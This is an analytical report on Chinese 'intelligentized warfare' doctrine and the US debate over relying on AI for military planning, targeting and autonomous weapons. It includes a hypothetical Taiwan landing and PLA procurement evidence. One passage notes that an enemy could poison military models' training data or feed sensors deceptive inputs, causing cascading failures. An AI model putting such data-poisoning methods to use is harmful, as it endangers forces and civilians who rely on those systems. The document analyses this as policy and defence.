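# Chinese "intelligentized warfare" and the US debate over reliance on AI in military planning

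## What is the argument about, and how does AI enter military planning?

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, use the term "intelligentized warfare" for a form of war they expect, in which armies build artificial intelligence into command, weapons and attempts to shape what the enemy thinks. US defence officials cite that ambition as a reason to adopt military AI quickly. Other officers and researchers in both countries respond that military planners may come to depend on software that fails once a war begins.

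The case for speed is clearest when two forces have similar strength. Suppose one uses software to sort intelligence, draft plans and match weapons to targets in minutes, while the other takes days to do the same work by hand. The slower force keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed, and it can lose even while it still has good ships and aircraft.

The case for caution is that this software's developers have no data from a modern war between great powers, so its outputs may be wrong just when commanders need them most. Officers under pressure may accept those outputs anyway, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a crisis, a false warning could lead one side to shoot first.

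These claims do not contradict each other. A country could lose a war because it adopted AI too slowly, and it could lose or start one because it adopted AI carelessly. The disagreement is over how fast to adopt AI, which tasks to give it, and what checks to place on it. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on his years as a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House to argue that agencies should ask where to automate, since whether to do so is no longer in doubt. He writes that too little automation leaves the old procedures in place under a new label, while too much causes staff to lose the habit of critical thought and makes it unclear who is responsible for a decision. His question has no general answer because staffs do several different kinds of work.

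### The institutions involved

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the Chinese government. The party commands it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

On the US side, "the Pentagon" means the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth runs the department, which sets policy and buys equipment. The Army, Navy and other services recruit and train the troops, and the combatant commands do the planning and fighting. Each of the eleven commands covers a region of the world or a particular task, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Indo-Pacific Command, in Hawaii, would direct a war with China. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced another, an Autonomous Warfare Command, to build and supply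 robotic systems for the whole military. It was still taking shape in December, when Vincent (2026) reported its next deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Congress pays for all this and attaches conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists several that concern AI. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its policy on autonomous weapons, notify Congress when it waives the policy's review requirements, and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. In 2026, a Senate panel approved further rules on military AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

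### How a staff plans an operation

A military staff is the group of officers who collect information for a commander, work out the options and turn the commander's choice into orders. US forces teach this work as a sequence of steps. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* lists seven: initiate planning, analyse the mission, develop courses of action (candidate plans), test them by analysis and wargaming, compare them, approve one, and write the plan or order. The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* merges comparison with approval and adds a final step of assessing the plan, which matters because the enemy reacts and the staff has to start again.

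Suppose a headquarters receives an order to keep a strait open to merchant ships. Its intelligence officers collect far more satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and reports from vessels at sea than they can look at. AI enters planning most easily at this stage. Software can pick out the few images that seem to contain a missile launcher, match two reports of the same vessel, and flag a ship that has changed its routine.

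The staff then defines the problem: what the higher command wants, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy is likely to try. A chatbot-style tool can pull the relevant lines out of a thousand pages of orders and reports, but it is much less reliable at judging the enemy's intentions. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates predictions that rest on physical laws, such as how far a missile can fly, from predictions about people, such as whether an adversary will fire it. According to the paper, nobody has accurate models or direct observations for predictions about people, and part of the uncertainty is irreducible.

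The staff then develops courses of action, such as escorting convoys through the strait, striking the missile batteries on the shore, or sending shipping by another route. It usually has time for only two or three. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the US Army's research laboratory that can produce dozens. Officers give it the mission and the situation as text and images, along with military doctrine. It returns candidate plans in seconds, while a staff needs hours or days, and revises them based on the officers' comments.

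The comparison also includes COA-GPT, which runs an approved plan through a simulation and scores the result. It adds 10 points when the plan destroys an enemy force or takes key terrain, subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats, and counts casualties on each side. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, admires the tool's speed but distrusts its score. The score ignores the enemy's will to fight, the civilian population and the confusion of real combat, and the simulation assumes that the staff knows where every unit is. The tool has a clear advantage in drafting, but a high score is weak evidence that a plan is good.

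COA-GPT then leaves the choice to the commander, who can pick only from options the software helped produce.

Choosing targets is a separate cycle, though in practice it overlaps with the rest. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published doctrine into four phases: set the goals, identify targets and the means to attack them, carry out the attack, and assess its effect. They consider using AI to help set goals more an aspiration than a practice so far. For the second phase, they cite reports of AI systems already in use. One method compares a person's daily movements with those of known suspects and adds the person to a list if the patterns match. During an attack, AI can track a target's location, and afterwards it can help estimate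 the damage so that staff can decide whether to strike again.

Much of this labour is clerical, as the planning of air strikes shows. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that US forces plan strikes on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. After the commander's guidance arrives, planners spend about 24 hours building a ranked list of targets. They spend another 30, partly overlapping, choosing a weapon for each target, an aircraft for each weapon, and then crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, for hundreds of targets at a time. Writing the formal order takes six more. Recently, planners have done much of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. The paper gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks losing patience with the wait in Iraq in 2003, when he wanted a few dozen known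 targets moved up the list and the cycle could not accommodate the change.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten this cycle considerably. Assigning aircraft and tankers resembles the scheduling that parcel companies already automate, and software could fill in the long, rigidly formatted orders. They would leave the planning of individual missions to the judgement of aircrews and planners. The gains they describe are forecasts, since the system they propose does not exist. They see the main obstacle as getting the data, which is spread across the files of many small units.

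A planner can also check whether a tanker schedule provides enough fuel, but nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's next move until the enemy moves. Much of the disagreement over AI in planning arises because some people are thinking of scheduling and others of forecasting.

### The kinds of AI involved

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information, proposes targets or drafts plans for a human to decide on. Such a system can describe a situation, forecast how it will develop or recommend an action, and many do only one of these. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use a stricter definition, in which a full system takes in data of every kind, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other headquarters and connects directly to existing military systems. Software that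 automates those steps does more than advise. In the US Army's Maven Smart System, for example, the software passes the target and the order to fire to an artillery unit once a human approves.

These systems rely mainly on two technologies. A classifier takes an image or a signal and attaches a label to it, such as "tank" or "no tank". Engineers can measure its errors by running it on examples whose labels they already know, although the result holds only for conditions like those in the examples. A large language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, such as a summary, an answer or a draft plan. It is far more flexible than a classifier but far harder to test, because a campaign plan has no known correct answer to check it against. CSET's researchers warn that these models can present false information confidently and invent reasons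 for it. A military staff may well use both technologies together. If a classifier labels a fishing boat as a warship and a language model then writes the evening intelligence summary, the commander may read the mistake in fluent prose without seeing the blurred image that caused it.

Military decision-support software is much older than chatbots, but language models have led developers to promise that it can do more. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that companies have begun to advertise systems that would both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

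An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person activates it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun say the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone has to believe it and act on it before anyone dies.

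The distinction between systems that help a person decide and systems that act by themselves can be unclear. The US Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, picks out a target and lets an operator decide whether to fire when it is in manual mode, but fires by itself in automatic mode.

US policy nonetheless depends on the line between weapons and software that advises. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, cover weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the rules do not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the review should address AI that plans and advises, which has no clear place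 in the current categories.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument is about the human's role in the "loop", the sequence that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

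US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The policy also does not ban autonomous weapons.

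The label depends on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, have suggested dropping the "loop" terms for weapons because they imply continuous human oversight where there may be none.

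The vocabulary has a different weakness when applied to planning software. A human is nearly always "in the loop", in the sense that somebody reads the output and approves it, so an outsider learns little from the term about whether that person could catch a bad recommendation. An officer who has an hour, the original images and a commander who welcomes doubts can catch one. An officer who has forty targets to clear in ten minutes is also in the loop, but is much less likely to catch it.

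### Observe, orient, decide, act

Both militaries argue about speed using an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown in the Korean War. Boyd described combat as a cycle of four steps that each side repeats: observe what is happening, orient (work out what it means), decide, and act. A pilot who completes the cycle faster turns again before his opponent has understood the previous turn. The opponent's responses then fit a situation that no longer exists, and he falls further behind each round. Military writers extended the idea from cockpits to whole headquarters, where planners follow the same order. They observe by gathering intelligence, orient by defining the problem, and decide by choosing a course of action.

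US officials use the term "decision advantage" for the ability to get through this cycle faster and better than the opponent, though discussion tends to focus on speed alone. Classifiers speed up observation and language models speed up the drafting of options, but a staff that has misread its opponent gains nothing by acting on the misreading sooner.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, stated both parts of the official position in a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but they are in tension. If both sides' software finishes in seconds, the person who approves its output becomes the slowest part of the cycle and comes under pressure to hurry. A commander could instead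 spend the saved hours checking the plan. Blanchard and Bruun count this among the benefits that decision-support systems should bring, since officers who no longer sift raw intelligence have more time to think. Whether commanders hurry or check depends less on the software than on how fast they believe the enemy is moving.

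## What does "intelligentized warfare" mean in Chinese military writing?

The Chinese term is 智能化战争 (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*). *Zhineng* means intelligence in the sense of mental ability, not secret information, and *hua* corresponds to the English ending "-ize". "Intelligentized warfare" is therefore a literal but awkward translation. Chinese authors who write in English often use "intelligent warfare" instead, as PLA colonel Liu (2023) does in *The New Evolution of Warfare*.

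Translators have rendered the word for the previous stage, 信息化 (*xinxihua*), less consistently. Official translators used "IT application" in 2017 and "informationized" in 2019, while foreign analysts mostly write "informatized". Anyone who searches the English versions for only one of these terms will miss much of the record.

### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, explained the stages in the 2013 edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy* using three ingredients of war: materials, energy and information. In mechanized war, armies use materials and energy, in the form of tanks, ships and aircraft, to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. In informatized war, the side with the advantage is the one whose networks let its forces act together and which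 can paralyse the enemy's chain of command by means such as cyberattack. In the next stage, intelligentized war, software begins to do some of the thinking that was done by people in the informatized stage, when networks only carried information to them.

Several authors treat this last step as inevitable. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* traces the argument through the PLA's newspapers and journals, mostly from 2018 to 2020. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University argue that AI will change warfare much as gunpowder did when it ended the dominance of the old infantry and cavalry, and as steam did when it led to warships and tanks. Li Minghai, at the same university, reasons from economics. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial societies with machines, and information societies with networks, so a society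 in which AI does much of the calculating will fight an intelligentized war. This reasoning is recognisably Marxist because it holds that the way a society produces things determines how it fights.

A theory of this kind makes it hard to argue that AI might change war only slightly, and Iida found nobody in the Chinese debate who did. He did find disagreement over how sharp the change will be. Wang Li, of the state electronics company CETC, expects AI to alter informatized war gradually, by making existing weapons more effective. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, places AI in the informatized stage because it is a branch of information technology, but thinks it could prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons if it advances far enough. Iida thinks the real source of the disagreement is how far writers expect AI to advance. Those who think it will soon match human intelligence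 expect a break with the past, while those who think it will remain an assistant expect continuity.

The question has practical consequences in China because the PLA bases its strategy on its judgement of what form war is taking. A commentary by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) on the 2019 white paper describes how this worked under earlier leaders. Mao Zedong planned to lure stronger invaders deep into Chinese territory and wear them down, and under Deng Xiaoping the emphasis moved to defending the country beyond its borders. If the leadership decides that the form of war has changed, the PLA's strategy, training and equipment should change too.

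### Three definitions that do not match

"Intelligentized warfare" has no official definition. Li Minghai gives one of the fullest definitions, describing an integrated form of war that is based on the "Internet of Things" (networks of connected devices) and uses intelligentized weapons and matching methods. Li describes it as being fought on land, at sea, in the air and in space, as well as in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain is the perceptions, judgement and will of commanders, leaders and populations, treated as a battlefield.

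Li Shijiang and his colleagues define intelligentized warfare as a form of war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's Army Infantry College, describe it as the highest form of informatized war, distinguished by "collaborative intelligence" between people and machines.

Whether a headquarters is fighting an intelligentized war depends on which of the three definitions is used. Suppose a staff uses a language model to draft its orders but commands ordinary ships with ordinary crews. It is not fighting an intelligentized war under Li Minghai's definition, because it lacks the required weapons and connected devices. It may well be under Ren and Jing's, since people and software share the planning. Under Li Shijiang's, the answer depends on how strictly "mainly" is read. A claim that the PLA is "preparing for intelligentized warfare" therefore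 means little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

### What the party has said since 2017

The idea entered the party's most authoritative document, Xi Jinping's report to the 19th party congress, in October 2017. The bilingual text in Xinhua's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017) contains the nine-character phrase 加快军事智能化发展, which the official translators rendered as "speed up development of intelligent military". The phrase appears in a long sentence about training, new kinds of forces and network-based joint operations. Xi spoke of making the military intelligent but did not yet name a new form of war.

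In its defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government wrote that war was moving towards its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" (China Daily's English text, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, 2019). NIDS read this as a new official judgement about the form of war. The government also acknowledged in the same passage that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better information systems, and still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

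That admission raised the question of whether an army that still lacks modern vehicles and networks should finish those first or start on AI at once. According to The Diplomat (2022), Xi told a Politburo meeting in July 2020 that the three processes should advance together, with AI helping to complete the other two. The party rejected the Western route, in which each stage followed the last, as unsuitable for China. Its Central Committee elaborated the idea at a plenum that October. The plenum also approved the party's proposals for the next five-year plan, according to the communiqué in Xinhua's *中国共产党第十九届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2020). CSET has translated those proposals into English.

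In the same year, the National Defense University published its own *Science of Military Strategy*, a different book from the Academy's 2013 work of the same title. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls the new book a decisive turn in doctrine that made intelligentized war the dominant model of future conflict. Mayer's article is a brief survey by a doctoral student in business administration, and its claim is stronger than the party's own documents support, because the party had just put AI alongside mechanization and networks, not above them.

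At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligent warfare and the laws that govern them. He also promised to "hasten the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", in the translation that ThePrint quotes. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* describes Xi's report as much more specific than the 2019 white paper because it named a type of capability to build. The instruction to study the laws of intelligent warfare suggests that the leadership did not consider them settled.

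The subject then moved into ordinary military education. By 2024 the PLA Navy's official newspaper was running a series to help naval personnel understand the basic characteristics of intelligent warfare, according to translations by the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI 2024).

Xi returned to intelligentization on 30 July 2026, when the Politburo held a study session on military modernization. An officer from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office briefed the members, and Xi then gave instructions for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Xinhua's account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), devotes one sentence to the subject: the PLA should make more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, deepen its networked information systems, and "gradually" build an intelligentized military system (逐步构建智能化军事体系).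 *China’s Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces* (Gokce, 2026) translates the last phrase as "intelligent military system".

In 2017 Xi had used the verb "speed up". The change to "gradually" may mean little, since he was now talking about an entire military system, which takes longer to build than a technology does. But it doesn't fit well with the view that China's leaders expect the new form of war to arrive within a few years. A week later the defence ministry was still using the 2020 formula. In Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国防部：加快供给先进战斗力 逐步构建智能化军事体系*, ministry spokesperson Chen Xi describes modernization as the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

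### How much weight a Chinese source can bear

Foreign accounts of the PLA often quote a colonel's newspaper essay and Xi's congress report in the same breath. Their authority is very different.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports, plenum documents, Xi's speeches | The leadership that commands the PLA | Direction and priorities | Methods, money, and what the terms mean |
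| Defence white papers | The government, writing partly for foreigners | The position Beijing wants other states to hear | Whatever it prefers to keep quiet |
| *Science of Military Strategy* textbooks | The National Defense University or the Academy of Military Science | What those institutions teach officers | Whether units train or fight that way |
| Journal articles | Individual officers, scholars and engineers | The range of detailed proposals | Whether anyone in command agrees |
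| Essays in *PLA Daily* and similar newspapers | Individual authors and the paper's editors | Which opinions officers may air in public | Whether an idea has any official support |

The most specific ideas come from the texts in the bottom two rows. The texts at the top are binding but contain almost no detail, and the PLA does not publish the operational regulations that would provide it.

Some authors also work for companies that would profit if China acted on their views, though the views may still be right. Li Fenglei, whose forecast of machine-led war appears below, works at a state missile and aerospace company. Wang Li, who urges China to invest in disruptive technologies such as AI, works for a military electronics company.

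In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for CNA, a US defence research organisation, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) compared 52 articles by Chinese writers. They found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare, though the writers shared the idea that war progresses from mechanized to informatized to intelligent. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude, in what they call a preliminary analysis, that the PLA is imagining a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. A survey like this is good evidence of what Chinese authors were discussing, but not of what the PLA had decided to do.

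Both the CNA survey and most of Iida's material date from before chatbots were in wide use, when military AI mainly meant image recognition, drones and game-playing programs. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a *PLA Daily* essay published on China Military Online on 12 November 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng write that AI now approaches or exceeds human performance at recognising images, planning routes and generating plans, though they cite no tests for this. Their essay is still a recent guide to how PLA authors expect the shift to intelligentized warfare to unfold, which they describe in three stages. AI first improves separate parts of an unchanged force. Once enough of the force depends on AI, commanders have to reorganise their headquarters and units around it. In the last stage, the force senses, decides and adapts largely by itself, under rules that people set.

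### Faster command, with people and machines sharing decisions

Most Chinese accounts begin with the limits of human commanders. Dong Jianmin claims in *China National Defense Daily* that no person can absorb all the changing information a future battlefield will produce, so a commander who relies on his own brain will decide too late. Orders that pass down a long chain from high command will reach the field even later.

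Xu Chunlei and colleagues propose a "command brain". They say that in informatized war, a command system is a tool outside the commander's mind. It collects and passes on information, and he makes the judgements. In intelligentized war, the system would become an extension of his thinking, and the two would decide jointly. Li Minghai goes further and describes three steps. In the first, people make the decisions that call for creativity while machines do the calculating. In the second, a "cloud brain" links scattered units, gathers their information and rearranges the network when an enemy attacks part of it. In the third, if neural networks advance far enough, AI makes strategic decisions with no human involvement. Li ties this last step to machines that deepen their self-awareness, so it is speculation about technology that does not exist rather than a plan.

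Other PLA authors object to that outcome. Yuan Yun and two colleagues from the Academy of Military Science divide authority by the level of the decision. At the tactical level, they would let AI systems command air, missile and network defence, because human reactions are too slow. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate resources, they would give AI part of the work. People would make the strategic decisions: when to start and end the fighting, who holds command, and whether to use weapons that kill on a large scale. People should also take direct command of a tactical action, they argue, if the situation is politically sensitive or unusually complex.

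Sheng, Liang and Song propose a newer way to gain speed without giving up control. Headquarters would write rules in advance instead of approving each action. The rules would set whom a unit may engage, how far its authority extends, and how it cooperates with neighbouring units. Many "micro-decision centres" would then act on those rules by themselves. The three writers expect humans to move from approving each step to supervising, and possibly in the end to standing outside the loop, while people remain the designers of the rules and the final judges.

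This is in tension with Mayer's reading of the 2020 textbook, in which AI speeds up centralized decisions and lets senior leaders watch operations in detail. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a headquarters that writes the rules for every unit has already centralized many decisions before fighting starts. But rules cannot anticipate everything, and neither account explains what a unit should do when the rules do not fit.

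### Unmanned forces and swarms

If software can direct tactical combat, people do not have to be at the front. Li Fenglei expects machines to take their place there while people move to the rear, where they choose the strategy and command the campaign. In this account, networks must connect all the machines, and the side with the better algorithms wins.

The favourite example is the swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, expects cheaper manufacturing to allow swarms of dozens, then hundreds, and in some cases thousands of drones. He says swarms are useful because they can keep operating after losing some drones, combine drones that scout, jam and attack, and force a defender to use expensive weapons on cheap targets.

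That last effect is simple arithmetic. An air-defence battery with 32 interceptor missiles ready to fire might face 60 cheap drones arriving ahead of 20 cruise missiles. If the crew fires one interceptor at each drone, it runs out before it has dealt with all the drones and has none left for the cruise missiles. If it holds fire, it has to guess which drones carry explosives. The drones don't need to be very sophisticated, but there must be a great many of them and they have to arrive together.

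Chinese writers also describe less conspicuous uses for drones. One commentary on naval war warns that losing crewed early-warning aircraft could leave a commander who relies on them half blind. It says drones could take over some of the searching, act as decoys, jam enemy electronics, and relay messages from high altitude for long periods. An essay in *PLA Daily* suggests that very small drones could assassinate individuals, slip into command posts to record conversations, or scout inside buildings during urban fighting.

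### Attacks on the system and on the mind

PLA writers describe a modern force as a 体系 (*tixi*), a "system of systems" made up of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons that depend on one another. By this reasoning, an attacker may be able to defeat a fleet by cutting the links that carry its targeting data, without sinking every ship. The idea belongs to the informatized stage and is older than the current interest in AI.

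AI creates new vulnerabilities. Sheng, Liang and Song worry that an enemy could poison the data from which a model learns, disrupt the networks that carry orders, or feed sensors deceptive inputs. They warn that one failure could then spread through automated decisions until the whole system collapses. They mean this as advice on defence, but the same methods could be used to attack a US force that has automated its own planning. They also think the balance between two systems will shift during a war because each side will keep retraining its software on fresh data, and that the side that learns faster will gain a larger advantage the longer the war lasts.

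The last big idea is to attack the people who make decisions. In *People's Daily*, Li Yi divides future war into physical, information and cognitive spaces. The aim in cognitive space is to weaken enemy commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist, while protecting one's own. He lists familiar means of doing this, cultural communication and the guidance of public opinion.

Dong Jianmin is more ambitious. He wants to analyse the enemy's actions and decisions in real time, take control of its command centre "through computer encoding", and eventually control the enemy's thoughts. Earlier theorists sought only to paralyse an opponent, but Dong wants to steer him. Real-time analysis is plausible, since software can look for habits in how a commander reacts. However, Dong describes no mechanism for controlling thoughts, which is not a known technique in the way that confusing a headquarters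 with false data is.

### A landing on Taiwan, fought in two ways

A hypothetical example, neither a forecast nor a known Chinese plan, shows how much these ideas would change warfare. Suppose the PLA has orders to land troops on Taiwan while keeping US ships at a distance.

In an informatized operation, satellites, aircraft and radar stations send data to a joint headquarters, where officers combine it into one picture, choose targets and send orders to missile units, air bases and ships. The first strikes hit radars, command posts and communications so that the defenders cannot coordinate. Piloted aircraft then suppress the remaining defenses, and ships carry soldiers to the beaches. The PLA's advantage comes from accurate weapons and shared information, but at each step officers at a headquarters have to notice a change, decide how to respond and pass on the order. This takes time, so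 a mobile missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be back inside before anything hits it.

In an intelligentized operation, headquarters writes the rules days in advance. Those rules might allow a group of drones over the coast to attack any launcher of a certain type inside a marked area. When a launcher appears, the drones identify it, select which of them will strike, and report afterwards. Other drones fly ahead of the missiles to draw the defenders' fire, and unmanned boats and ground robots go in before the soldiers. The PLA has at least rehearsed something similar on camera. World Journal's *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系 加強無人技術作戰應用* describes a state television documentary in which a four-legged robot armed with rockets supports a landing drill alongside drones and unmanned boats.

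The campaign against Taiwan's will to resist would begin before the ships sail. Software would sort the population into groups and test which messages frighten or discourage each one. It would also analyze how particular commanders had behaved in past exercises, so that planners could time a feint for when a certain general was likely to commit his reserves. During the landing, false orders and invented news of surrenders would reach units whose communications had just failed. Much of this is old-fashioned psychological warfare, which AI would make cheaper and quicker to adjust.

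If a US destroyer entered the marked area, the drones might attack it under a simple rule, and a tactical machine would have made a decision about war with the United States. Yuan's exception for politically sensitive cases would return that decision to a person. But a war over Taiwan would involve many such cases, including foreign merchant ships, Japanese patrol aircraft and missile batteries beside hospitals. If the PLA applied the exception seriously, people would have to make many of the decisions it had meant to automate, which would slow the intelligentized operation and make it much more like the informatized one.

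### How much of it is American?

The PLA has long modernized by watching the United States fight. According to the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, the precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War shocked the PLA into "high-tech" development under Jiang Zemin, and the later US campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq encouraged informatization under Hu Jintao. In the 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology, and warned that China faced technological surprise and a widening gap between generations of weapons. Sheng, Liang and Song also list foreign competition among the forces driving the change.

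PLA officers have also borrowed American vocabulary. They use Boyd's OODA loop, an American theory of air combat, to explain why they must decide faster than Americans. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's Army Academy of Armored Forces, defends the role of human commanders by placing them at the centre of the loop. The 2026 essay proposes building AI into it.

The other stimulus was the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It won by four games to one at Go, a game of territory and encirclement that originated in China. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study also refers to AlphaGo. The victory would interest a military reader because Go has far too many positions for a computer to check them all, so the program seemed to show something like strategic judgement. But AlphaGo had advantages that a commander lacks, since both Go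 players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program could practise millions of times.

Most of the uses that PLA authors propose closely resemble American ideas. Swarms of autonomous weapons, rapid processing of sensor data and quicker decisions all appear in "mosaic warfare", a US concept for building a force out of many small units that commanders can recombine, and in "decision-centric warfare", which aims to give the enemy more problems than he can handle in time. The Chinese emphasis on the cognitive domain is more distinctive, although the American concepts also involve attacking a commander's ability to decide by overloading him with problems. Li Yi and Dong go beyond confusing the commander and want to influence his will, which Li Yi would do through public opinion.

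China's approach differs from the American one more clearly in its timing. US forces mechanized and networked before adding AI, while the PLA is attempting all three at once, partly out of ambition and partly because it started late.

### A theory of the mind, or a label for modernization?

Foreign readers disagree about what this literature describes. The Japanese analyst Koichiro Takagi sees a distinct theory of war centred on the human mind. On his reading, the contest over what leaders and populations believe sets the Chinese concept apart, since other countries are also pursuing drones and faster planning. Li Minghai's definition supports this reading because it treats the cognitive domain as a place where war is fought. The essays by Li Yi and Dong also support it, as does Mayer's description of the 2020 textbook, which gives operations against the mind a prominent place.

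A more sceptical reader would call "intelligentized" a loose label that officials attach to whatever they already planned to modernize. The definitions conflict. Ren and Jing note that intelligentized war was once only a subcategory of informatized war, alongside "digital" and "networked" war. The defence ministry's formula combines engines, networks and AI in a single phrase, so every branch of the PLA can claim that its preferred projects qualify.

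The authority of the sources helps to decide between these meanings. In the military chapter of Xi's 2017 report, the white paper's passage on the changing form of war and Xinhua's account of the July 2026 session, the leadership links intelligentization to unmanned weapons, networks and joint operations. None of the three links it to the cognitive domain. This doesn't prove that the leadership excludes that domain, because Xinhua publishes summaries and a government has reasons not to advertise plans for manipulating foreign publics. The 2026 essay in *PLA Daily* doesn't make the link either, though it discusses at length machines that share the work of thinking with a military's own commanders.

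The public record better supports the sceptics on official policy and Takagi on what is original in the theory. It would be a mistake to present the most striking sentence from a newspaper essay as the PLA's plan. To show that the theory of the mind had become policy, an analyst would need other evidence, such as units with that mission, exercises that practise it and funding for both.

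## How far has China got in using AI for command?

The PLA is experimenting with AI for nearly every task a headquarters performs. Public sources show the experiments fairly clearly, but contain little information about how many headquarters use the resulting software or how well it would work in a war.

There are four kinds of evidence about China's progress. Doctrine, such as Xi's speeches and the PLA's textbooks, shows what the leadership wants. Research papers show what a team reports having built, usually in a laboratory, and procurement notices show what a military unit hoped to buy. Only fielded systems, which ordinary units own and train with, show what the PLA can do, and very little of the public evidence concerns them.

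A planning tool can fail at any stage between research and use by military units. Researchers might show only that their software drafts good orders for one fictional landing. A unit might then advertise for a similar tool and receive no usable bid, or a company might deliver one that officers soon abandon. Some Chinese military writers make a similar point. In October 2026 *PLA Daily* ran an essay arguing that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability. Its examples were muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons, which it argued changed war through organisation, tactics and command, not through technology alone.

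The closest thing to public evidence of a fielded system is a PLA exercise with the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco. Singer and Graham (2025), in *New Products Show China’s Quest to Automate Battle*, report that the system sent out drones and used their data to model the battlefield, then tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Defense One (2025) links the product to the Information Support Force, a branch created in 2024 that is building a network to combine data from operational units. If the description of the exercise is accurate, one product already covers most of the targeting cycle. But the exercise shows only that a unit had the system on one occasion, not how many units have one or whether it would work against an enemy who was jamming the drones.

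### What PLA units have asked to buy

Procurement notices are a much larger body of evidence. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a commercial language model to find the notices in a larger collection, and had the model translate them into English. They then read many of the notices themselves, looking for those on command, intelligence and targeting, and checked the translations against the Chinese text. The PLA wrote the notices to attract companies, especially ones that had never worked for it, which helps to explain why some are so specific.

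One unit wanted software to record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict where they would lead. Another request was for a tool to help commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad. A third was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In targeting, most requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing strike damage. Many requests were for detecting ships and submarines, where the PLA worries about American superiority.

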